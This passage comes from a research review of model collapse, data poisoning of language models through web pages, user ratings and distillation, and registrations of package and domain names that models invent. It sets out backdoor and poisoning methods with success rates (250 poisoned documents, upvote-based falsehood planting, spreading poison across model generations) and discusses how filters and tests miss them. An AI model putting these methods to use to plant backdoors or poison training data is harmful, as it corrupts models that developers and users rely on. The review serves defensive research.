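Detecting and filtering synthetic text has worked in at least one experiment with repeated training. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) reports success with two small models, GPT-2 and a 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, over ten rounds of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. These conditions favour a detector, because the synthetic text came from small models writing about familiar material. Text from newer models is harder to distinguish from a person's.

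Provenance records are notes on where a text came from, ideally including the date and the model that wrote it. None of these experiments tested such records. The researchers produced the synthetic text themselves, so they always knew its source, unlike a company collecting web pages. Records would be particularly useful against subliminal learning, because they could be used to check whether the teacher and student share a base model, which cannot be determined from the text. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, are a partial substitute. Xie and Hu list them among the proposed remedies, but they only help if the company that runs the model adds them and nobody rewrites the text.

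Using several different models may also slow the loss of variety, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues from experiments with small models trained on WikiText-2. The experiments divided a fixed amount of text among the models, so adding models left each one with less to learn from.

### How the loops differ from commercial training

| Experiment | Largest model | Original data kept | New text in each round | Rounds |
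|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million parameters | None or 10% | As much as WikiText-2, about 2 million tokens | 9 |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 125 million | None or all | 470 million tokens | Up to 10 |
| Gu and colleagues | 125 million | None | 1,000 passages of 64 tokens | 50 |
| Song and colleagues | 7 billion | None in the main tests | 5,000 programs | 5 |

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 32,000 times as many tokens as TinyStories contains. Because of this difference in scale, the experiments' percentages may not hold for commercial models, where they could be higher or lower. In theory, more data reduces random losses but not a consistent bias.

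Commercial developers also mix data from many sources and filter it. People do some of the filtering earlier, because they tend to publish the answers they find useful and discard the rest. Their selection adds outside information that a closed loop lacks. It is less effective at removing mistakes that people do not notice, such as a plausible but nonexistent package name in a tutorial that nobody has tried to follow.

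Synthetic data can improve a model when it comes from a stronger model and is used for only one round of training. Song and colleagues mention Magicoder, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems that a GPT model wrote based on real code. It scored 70.7% on HumanEval, the original version of the test in the earlier table, compared with 32.8% for Code Llama-7B before its loop began. The models differ in other ways, but the result shows that training on model output does not always cause a decline.

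Feedback in real systems can be faster than these loops if it bypasses training. A system that searches the web may retrieve a page that its own model wrote the day before. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses lose variety when it retrieves documents it wrote. Keeping the original training data would not prevent this, because the loop runs through the search results and does not change the model's weights.

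## Experiments on deliberate poisoning through feedback loops

The loops in the previous section did damage without an attacker. But developers take much of their training data from people they do not know, so an outsider can try to shape a small part of a future model. The three main ways are to change web pages that a company later collects for pretraining, to rate a chatbot's answers if the company trains on ratings, and to plant something in one model that reappears in its output and reaches the next model. Only the last two need a feedback loop, though researchers have studied the first most.

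In many of the experiments, the attacker plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase (the trigger). In others, the attacker tries to change what the model tells everyone, such as which of two companies it recommends.

### Expired web addresses

Many image datasets are too large to publish as files, or raise copyright and privacy problems, so their maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Users download the images themselves. If a listed domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

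In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked the price of expired domains in ten web-scale datasets. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. The researchers bought six domains per dataset, logged the requests they received, and returned only error messages. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

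The researchers tested poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a newly trained model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method, and found none.

The maintainers of six datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The researchers added a hash check to the most popular downloading program. The check blocks this attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who used the check would lose about 62% of the available images. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper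 had no hashes.

Wikipedia is vulnerable because developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any vandalism present at that moment, even though volunteers usually remove it quickly. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when the snapshot would reach most articles. Using past edits and making none themselves, they estimated that well-timed changes could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. This estimate ignores obstacles such as blocked accounts. They suggested holding each snapshot back so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

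### Why the number of documents matters

Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

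The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so it is possible to compare this result with the old assumption.

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | About 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | About 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 83,000 | 0.0003% |
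| 13 billion | 260 billion | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depended on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, collecting more data would be a defence. An attacker would need about nine million documents to make up 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, more data does not help, and collecting from more websites gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents.

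Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean data. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the learned association. The pattern held in their other tests. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

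This does not establish that 250 documents could compromise a leading commercial model. The largest model in the experiment trained on less than 2% as much text as Llama 3. The researchers also used about 20 training tokens per parameter, and never more than 40, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used nearly 1,900. Producing gibberish is simple, and a more complicated behaviour may take more examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about a backdoor that steals data.

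*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poisoned data changes with a model's size and over the course of training. This is compatible with a constant number of poisoned documents being enough to implant a trigger, because the result concerns how well models predict clean text, not whether a trigger works.

### From a web comment to a trained model

An attacker who owns no websites could still post comments on other people's. To reach a model, a comment has to get through the software that extracts text from the page and the filters that developers apply afterwards. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this using stored web pages and the open filters behind the Dolma 3 dataset. They inserted the comments into copies of the pages, so nothing appeared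 on a live site.

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about 0.13% of pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset.

The comparison with the 250-document result is loose. The estimate counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, but only about 23% had a form that accepts comments without an account. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Graf and colleagues also used only one set of filters, and companies' private filters may remove more.

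They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.001% of the training tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the rate was 53.6% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for an unpoisoned one. With 100 times as much poison, the rate after fine-tuning was still only 54.0%. The smallest model kept more of the effect after fine-tuning.

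*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested two designs of backdoor for agents in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using poison that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Backdoors of one design survived fine-tuning and two further stages of clean training, but those of the other were much weaker. The surviving backdoors may have outlasted the company preferences because clean training examples include many ordinary questions and recommendations but almost never a secret trigger, so they do less to weaken the backdoor.

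### Teaching a falsehood with upvotes

Some companies train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update to ChatGPT. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a malicious user to get a model trained on text of their choosing, even though users can't write the answers they rate. The simulated attacker put a true statement and a false one in the prompt, asked the model to choose between them at random, and upvoted the false one.

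The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. One false statement described a made-up animal, the "wag", as real. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?" False financial news raised the rate at which the model chose the false option from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either case.

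The number of malicious ratings again mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, it went back to its original answers about the wag and the financial news, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the data. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, 16% of the answers were false. The exception was insecure code, where after 200 malicious ratings among 2,000, the model turned off a check of a website's security certificate in 60% of its programs. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

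The results above come from a training method that learns from single ratings. A second method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, produced an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. These figures suggest that the second method is considerably more resistant to poisoning, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

The simulated attacker writes prompts and rates answers, as a user of a real service can. The training is less realistic, because the researchers put all the malicious ratings straight into it, whereas a company may select only some ratings, combine them with other signals or remove suspicious accounts. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to make the random choice, it gave the false statement 43% of the time, but they did not train it on the ratings. They tested at most 100 ordinary ratings for each malicious one, and a popular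 service could have a far higher ratio.

If a service retrains repeatedly, malicious users can also influence each round through the outputs they select. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such a loop can still settle on what genuine users prefer. It also designs attacks in which a rival company directs the malicious users in an attempt to push the loop away from those preferences.

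### Passing planted content to the next model

A poisoned model could infect a later one if developers train on its answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* by fine-tuning Llama 3 models on data that was 2% poison. They then asked the models ordinary questions and counted how many answers contained the planted content.

In the results Liang and colleagues tabulated, existing poisoning methods put the planted content in at most 1.1% of the poisoned model's answers, and often in almost none. A backdoor activates only when a question contains its trigger, and a planted opinion about a politician appears only in answers to questions about him. In the question collections they examined, at most 0.24% of questions concerned the planted subjects.

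They conclude that training on synthetic data strongly resists ordinary poisoning. This conclusion is convincing for backdoors with rare triggers, but less so for planted claims. In a collection of 939,343 questions, 0.24% is about 2,250, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred examples can matter even in a very large dataset. An invented package name could spread this way if a company generated training data from ordinary coding questions.

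Liang and colleagues also built poison designed to spread, by placing the planted text inside answers to unrelated questions. One version appeared in 62% to 88% of the model's answers, depending on the content. Poison that starts at 2% of the training data and appears in most of the model's output can grow from one model to the next, while poison that falls from 2% to 0.1% will probably die out. But spreading also makes the content easier to notice. A better-disguised version appeared in as few as 14% of answers, yet a person who read 30 answers would still have a 99% chance of seeing it, though perhaps without recognising it as planted.

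Other experiments concern distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Their results conflict:

- *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that a backdoor could pass to the student when its trigger combined several common words. The effect grew stronger as more of the training questions contained at least one of them.
- *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used the same type of trigger, but the student did not learn the backdoor, which made the teacher refuse requests. It did pick up the teacher's knowledge of a benchmark.
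- *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) put questions with the trigger into the student's training data. Its Gemma students responded to the trigger only at the end of an instruction, while their teachers responded to it anywhere. Students that trained on the poisoned examples without a teacher behaved the same way, so the examples themselves probably taught the backdoor. In the Qwen family, by contrast, the teacher was essential.

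A broad tendency may pass from one model to another more easily than a backdoor because it affects many answers. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately used subliminal learning to pass on a chosen social bias. They had a biased teacher model write harmless-looking stories and code, then filtered the results. Student models trained on the remaining text acquired the bias and kept most of their general ability.

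The main results in all these studies concern one model teaching another. There is little evidence on what happens in later rounds, but the worry about feedback loops is that planted content could last through many rounds while mixing with human text. To test this, researchers would need to plant a claim and a backdoor in the same first model, repeat the training for several rounds with different amounts of human text, and track the claim and the backdoor separately.

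### What filters and tests can catch

Removing duplicate documents had no effect on the comments in Graf and colleagues' test, because the tool compared whole pages and did not treat two different pages as duplicates when they shared a comment. A filter that examined comments separately could find the repetition, or developers could discard all comments. Graf and colleagues propose handling comments separately and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but they did not test either idea.

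Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that the gibberish used in attacks like Souly and colleagues' survived this rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, while a false claim in ordinary language survived in 65%. Rewriting therefore helps against strange strings of characters, but it keeps most fluent false claims and improves their wording.

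Liang and colleagues tried a filter that looks for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. It caught 87% of the crudest version of their spreading poison but only 33% of a disguised version, and it wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples. If 2,000 of the 100,000 examples in a dataset contained the disguised poison, the filter would catch about 660 of them and wrongly flag more than 13,000 clean ones. Cho and colleagues suggest a different score for screening synthetic text, but only as a possible step towards a defence.

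A company could limit how many ratings it accepts from each user. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100 ratings. This makes an attack harder, but not by much if accounts are free. The company could also ignore ratings of answers that merely repeat text from the prompt, since the attack depends on such answers. Hillel and colleagues included neither measure in their experiments, so the effectiveness of both is unknown.

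Tests after training can easily miss a backdoor. The poisoned agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* matched clean models on general benchmarks and showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger. At that rate, a tester who tried 1,000 such prompts would have no more than a 45% chance of seeing it once. Trying phrases similar to the trigger may not help either, because such phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Planted claims are easier to find, since they need no trigger, but a general knowledge test will not reveal a false claim about one company or one software package. Developers would have to ask about that subject, perhaps by comparing the old and new models' answers to a large set of real users' questions.

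Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if the developer hasn't found it. Souly and colleagues tested this on a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. A developer who doesn't know how the poison got in would find it hard to judge how much clean training is enough.

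## Registry and domain records of invented names in use

Laboratory studies show that models repeat invented names and that agents will fetch resources registered under those names. Registry and domain records can help show whether this also happens outside the laboratory, because they record when someone registers a name and, for packages, how often it is downloaded. They rarely show why someone registered the name or downloaded the package. An attacker who registers a name that models invent may have got it from a model or thought of it independently, and a developer who installs the package may have got the name from a chatbot, an old tutorial or memory.

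### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

Models kept telling developers to run `pip install huggingface-cli` to get the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The correct command is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. In the best-known test of such an invented name, described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (2024), Lanyado of the security company Lasso Security registered the wrong name on PyPI with an empty package. He counted more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months.

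Even this count is uncertain. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency*, which quotes the news site The Register, dates the upload to December 2023 and gives the three-month total as more than 15,000.

Download counts can also overstate the number of victims, because security scanners and mirrors, which keep copies of a whole registry, download new packages automatically. To allow for this, Lanyado uploaded a second package with a meaningless name, blabladsa123, which no developer would want. He does not give its download count or say how he used it to decide which downloads were authentic.

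A control of this kind can correct for the automatic traffic that every new package attracts, but not for repeated installations by the same project. Many companies run servers that rebuild their software from scratch after every change. A server that did this 20 times a day would download the package 1,800 times in 90 days, so 17 such servers could account for all 30,000 downloads.

The count also does not show that a model supplied the name. The tool is called huggingface-cli, so a person could easily guess the wrong installation command. By February 2024, the installation instructions for Alibaba's GraphTranslator project also contained that command. Anyone who followed them would have downloaded Lanyado's package without asking a model anything. The Register's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, attributes the installations to bad advice from AI, but *Hallucination Creates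 Security Holes* says the cause of the downloads is unclear.

The test shows that an outsider who registers a plausible wrong name can get a package into a large company's instructions, and very probably onto other people's computers. A malicious package might not have lasted three months, though, because the scanners that inflate download counts also look for malware.

### An accidental test of published names

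Churilov's study of five newer models contains better evidence on how often people register invented names. On 29 April 2026, he sent PyPI's security team and Socket a list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day he accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until he removed it on 7 November. Part of the study's evidence came from this mistake.

This created a natural experiment, in which an event that nobody planned as a test divides the subjects into groups. If attackers use published lists, they should register the published names more often than similar unpublished ones. Churilov preregistered the analysis by writing down the groups and the statistical test before looking at the results.

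The published group contains the 104 names in his corrected list. The main comparison group contains 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. He sorted the names into categories by frequency and length and kept only the categories with names from both groups, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

| Comparison | Published names registered by 7 November | Unpublished names registered by 7 November |
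|---|---|---|
| Main test, matched names | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 (2.0%) |
| All invented names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and publication had no detectable effect. However, the test could have missed a large effect because the groups were small. Churilov calculates that it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise.

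Nobody registered any of the 87 matched names. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower among published names to 2.5 points higher. This is some evidence against a rush to register the published names, but it cannot rule out a doubling of the registration rate. If publication had raised the rate from 1% to 2%, there would still be a 17% chance that all 87 names remained free (0.98 to the power 87).

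Few attackers may have seen the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads from an open archive and one public copy of the repository. Attackers also had little need for the list, since anyone can ask the models for names. His run cost about $1,160, and a smaller search would cost much less.

The experiment does not show whether people are more likely to register a name because models invent it. The names that models invent also sound right to developers, who often publish new packages for honest reasons. A third group of equally plausible names that none of the models produced would help test this. If people also registered 1% of those names in six months, the 25 registrations would be ordinary activity.

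### What the new owners uploaded

Only one of the 25 registrations has a confirmed link to malware. Someone registered that name on npm after the models had invented it, and npm removed the package and replaced it with a placeholder. Another package was empty, and its publisher noted that it was there to reserve the name. Only one name from the list printed in an earlier version of Churilov's paper was registered, and its package contained no code. The other 22 packages contain files that Churilov did not inspect, so they could be malware, useful software or researchers' tests.

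Among the unpublished names, the typical registration came 89 days after 30 April, and the earliest came after 13 days. A company that checks a new package name only once, on the day a model suggests it, would miss most of these registrations. Adaptive unlearning, the training method, treats every registered name as real, so about one invented name in 90 would have changed from "invented" to "real" in its labels over six months.

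Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before he ran the models. He counted these separately from the 2,282. The names may have been in the models' training data, perhaps in a warning about the malware, or the models may have generated the same plausible names that the attackers chose.

He calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, because the models still suggest them after the malware is gone. This is doubtful for the 13 npm names, because npm had replaced those packages with its own placeholders, which prevent attackers from registering the names. Socket judged a similar placeholder on his earlier list to be unexploitable. The other ten are PyPI names whose packages no longer exist, and they are a greater concern if PyPI allows people to register them again.

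### Domains that models invent

Attackers can register invented web domains as well as packages. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "phantom squatting" and published a large study of it in 2026.

Unit 42's software researched 913 well-known brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about them, such as a request for the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. Two small commercial models from 2025, which Unit 42 does not name, then answered the prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. The answers contained 2.1 million different URLs. Unit 42 checked whether each one led to a working server and whether threat intelligence systems had marked it as dangerous.

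| Temperature | Addresses that led nowhere |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.6% |
| 0.7 | 32.5% |
| 1.5 | 43.1% |

Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 did not reduce the share of dead addresses. Unit 42 considers an address especially valuable to an attacker if a model produces it even at 0.1, or if both models produce it.

The systems flagged 13,229 addresses (0.6%) as malicious, and the share was similar at every temperature. About two-thirds of these were flagged for malware and a sixth for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or payment details). Unit 42's own software asked all the questions and nobody followed the links, though Unit 42 concludes that models are "actively recommending" malicious sites to users. Some prompts were designed to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise, so ordinary users might see a different rate.

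A model may also have learned a flagged address from its training data rather than invented it. Unit 42 rules this out because both models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains it identified, but not all of its examples fit that timeline. On 1 April 2025, an attacker registered a domain that imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates. One model came out that same month and the other in June, so the second model's training data could have included the address. Another domain, which imitated a European bank, had existed before and was re-registered. Unit 42 does not give registration dates for the full set of 13,229 addresses.

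### A count that does not add up

Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered invented domains that an attacker could buy. This number is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study.

An attacker can buy a web address only if its root domain, the part that people register, is unregistered. If a bank owns "examplebank.com", an attacker cannot buy "help.examplebank.com" but can buy "examplebank-help.com" if nobody has registered it. Unit 42 says that only about 87,630 (10.8%) of the 809,455 addresses that led nowhere had an invented, unregistered root. The others had an invented subdomain, such as "help", or an invented page on a registered domain.

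Each address has one root domain, so 87,630 addresses can contain at most 87,630 different roots, and probably fewer because several addresses can share one. The figure of 250,000 is almost three times that maximum. Unit 42 may have counted invented subdomains as separate domains, but an outsider could not register those subdomains.

Unit 42 classifies half of the 809,455 failures as invented pages, which is also puzzling. The check used the domain name system (DNS) to test whether each domain existed, and a DNS lookup doesn't include the part of an address that names a page. A missing page on a working website should therefore have passed.

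Palo Alto Networks sells URL filtering and recommends it in the same article, so it has a commercial reason to present the threat as large. The measurements may still be right, but they are hard for outsiders to check because Unit 42 conceals the models' names and most of each domain, and provides the full domains only on request.

### A domain predicted 23 days early

The study found domains that attackers registered after the models had produced them. On 8 March 2026, the two models between them generated 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the site of a national postal service's marketplace. The domain appeared at all three temperatures. Somebody registered it 23 days later, on 31 March, and put up a copy of the marketplace that stole card details and identity data. In another case, an attacker registered a domain 51 days after the models had first produced it and used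 it to offer a malicious Android app.

These cases show that models can produce a domain before a criminal registers it, but not that the criminal got the idea from a model. Phishing sites have long combined a brand's name with an obvious word, and several of Unit 42's examples do the same, with endings such as "-login", "business" and "post-app". A list of tens of thousands of such combinations is likely to include some that criminals later choose independently.

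In the marketplace case, Unit 42 recovered files showing that the attacker had built the fake site with an AI coding assistant. It argues that the attacker and Unit 42's own software arrived at the domain name by "the same mechanism". In the logs Unit 42 describes, the assistant copies shop pages and writes the site's code. Unit 42 reports no exchange in which the assistant suggested the domain, and no evidence that victims reached the site through a chatbot.

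A fairer test would compare two watchlists of equal size for the same brands, one of domains that models invented and one of domains that a simple script generated by joining each brand to common words. If criminals registered the models' domains much more often, the models would be predicting criminals' choices better than the script. Unit 42 does not report this comparison or how many domains on its own watchlist were eventually registered.

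### PhantomRaven and the source of a name

Security companies have also applied the word "slopsquatting" to large groups of malicious packages. In October 2025, Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Each package contained only a harmless program that printed "Hello, world!", but listed another component at an outside web address. npm fetched that component during installation and ran its code, which collected email addresses and information about the user's computer and their company's build systems.

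Koi Security says that the attacker chose names that models invent and that victims installed the packages on the advice of AI, but its article includes no prompt or model answer to support either claim. The main example is "unused-imports", a shortened form of the real package name, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Either a model or a person could shorten the name this way. The code-checking tool ESLint has long let developers leave out "eslint-plugin-" in its configuration files, so many developers know the plugin by its short name.

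Other PhantomRaven names suggest different tricks. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) adds 83 packages, many of which use the names of companies such as Airbnb and Adobe. Some names in the campaign look like internal company software, and one package had a version numbered 99.0.0. Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* (2026) explains why another campaign used such high numbers. If a public package has the same name as a company's private one, an installer may choose whichever has the higher version number. This attack, known as dependency confusion, doesn't require a model, because the attacker only has to learn or guess the private name.

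In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, written for the security company Endor Labs, Misal and Raj (2026) report 88 more packages. They also use the word "slopsquatting", but they explain some of the names as a bet that developers would leave out a prefix such as "@graphql-codegen/", which would be a human error.

The person behind the packages later told Endor Labs that the packages were security research, meant to provide evidence for disclosures or bug bounties (rewards for reporting weaknesses). One account name in Koi Security's list contains "hackerone", the name of a bug bounty platform. Misal and Raj had doubted an earlier claim of this kind because the packages collected more data than a test needs and carried no notice for the people affected. They softened their article after the exchange and say that no passwords or keys appear to have left the victims' computers. Koi Security had described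 the campaign as actively stealing these credentials.

In *What is Slopsquatting?*, written for the security company Aikido, Durnas says she thinks slopsquatting is happening but acknowledges that her company cannot prove what attackers intend. The package unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests that some of these may come from developers following AI recommendations, and others from developers reinstalling old projects or using outdated documentation. She also mentions react-codeshift, a package name that spread through AI-written instructions before a researcher claimed it.

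A case like PhantomRaven needs separate evidence for where the attacker found the package name and where the victim found it. An attacker could choose a name because people use it as a short form of a real package's name, and a victim could still install it because a model suggested it. Model answers that included the name before it was registered would show that the attacker could have found it through a model, especially if it came up often. The attacker's notes or chat logs would be stronger evidence. For the victim, the best evidence would be a coding assistant's log of the suggestion followed by the installation. The published accounts of PhantomRaven include none of this evidence.

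### The campaign of August 2026

It is also unclear whether AI invented the package names in a larger campaign on npm. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* reports that somebody published more than 700 packages within 48 hours. The packages are clearly malware, since they download a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The headline calls the campaign "AI slopsquatting", but the article says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatting or randomly generated misspellings.

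According to Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages*, the attacker's software seems to create names by joining terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") to other words, as in "dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery". Socket's *Flooding Dropper* counts 789 different packages and does not mention invented names.

A model may have helped to write these names, but that alone would not make them slopsquatting, which depends on other people's models later producing the same names. Models are unlikely to repeat such a long string of loosely related words. The version numbers, many of which begin with 35, would also be consistent with an attempt at dependency confusion.

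### A rough estimate of exposure

Churilov's data allow a rough estimate of how often a model's answer points to a package that someone has registered under an invented name. Suppose coding assistants produce a million outputs and 3% of them contain an invented package name, which is within the range he measured for the newer models. That gives 30,000 outputs. If every invented name is equally common, then

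names registered later: 30,000 × 25/2,282 ≈ 330 outputs

names registered with confirmed malware: 30,000 × 1/2,282 ≈ 13 outputs

The second figure depends on a single malicious package among 2,282 names, so the true figure could be anywhere from below 1 to about 70 outputs per million.

Equal weighting is also unrealistic. In Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models invented averaged about 26 mentions each, while the other 2,178 averaged 1.7. The malicious package had one of the less common names. If that name came up as often as the average for its group, the estimate falls to about 8 outputs per million. But a sensible attacker would choose a common name, and one malicious package with an average name from the group of 104 would account for about 120 outputs per million. The uninspected packages add more uncertainty.

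| Assumption | Outputs per million that point to malware |
|---|---|
| All names equally common, one malicious package | 13 |
| The malicious package's name is as common as the average unpublished name | 8 |
| The malicious package has an average name from the group of 104 instead | 120 |
| All names equally common, and all 22 uninspected packages are malicious too | 300 |

These figures count outputs, which may not lead to infected computers. A developer may notice the mistake, a company's controls may block the package, or the registry may already have removed it. Nobody has measured outside the laboratory what proportion of such outputs lead to an installation while the malware is still available. If one in ten of the 13 outputs did, there would be about one infection per million outputs.

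The estimate also leaves out the 23 names that had hosted malware earlier, and it applies only to models and questions like those in Churilov's study. Small models that people run on their own computers can invent names several times as often. Better figures would require data that registries and AI companies hold separately. A registry can count installations of a suspicious package, and an AI company can search its logs for answers that recommended it. If installations rose soon after recommendations increased, and fell when the company stopped its model from giving the name, that would be good evidence that people were installing the package because the model recommended it.

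## Model output found on the web and in later training

The best-documented case of an invented name spreading through public text is the npm package name react-codeshift. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a single upload of AI-written skills.

### One invented name in 237 repositories

On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 skills written by a language model to a public GitHub project. At least two of them told agents to run "npx react-codeshift" to update old code. The npx command runs an npm package and offers to download it if it is not already installed, but nobody had ever published a package called react-codeshift. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

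Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name while searching GitHub for npx commands that point to missing packages. He registered it on 14 January 2026 with an empty package. By then the name appeared in 237 repositories, and he traced every copy to the October upload. About 100 were forks (copies of a whole project) with the file still in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Many of the people who copied the project may never have opened the file.

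The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and security scanners, and 12 over the next five days. He says downloads of an unwanted name normally stop after the first day, so he concludes that agents following the skills caused the later ones. That is plausible, but a person could also have typed the command.

The claim that a model invented the name react-codeshift is also an inference. Durnas, Eriksen's colleague, calls it a guess, since nobody has published the model's original answer. Ordinary documentation contains similar errors. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following instructions for the database tool MikroORM that included a command to run a nonexistent package. But a model wrote the 47 skills, so it is the most likely source of the name.

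Nobody has shown that a later model learned the name from these copies. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, so only a few of the 237 nearly identical files might remain in the training data. A later model that suggested react-codeshift might also have blended the same two names independently. Researchers could check by giving the same coding questions to models whose training data ended before October 2025 and to their successors. If the older models suggest the name as often as the newer ones, the copies probably made no difference.

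### How much of the web models have written

Four large studies have estimated how much text on the web comes from models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of such text on 10% of English pages in July 2026. The other two studies covered only new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 35% of new websites by mid-2025, and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing company Graphite, put it at half of new articles.

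All four relied on detectors of AI text. A detector's false-positive rate (FP) is the share of human text that it wrongly flags, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of model text that it misses. If it flags a share f of all pages, then

true share = (f − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

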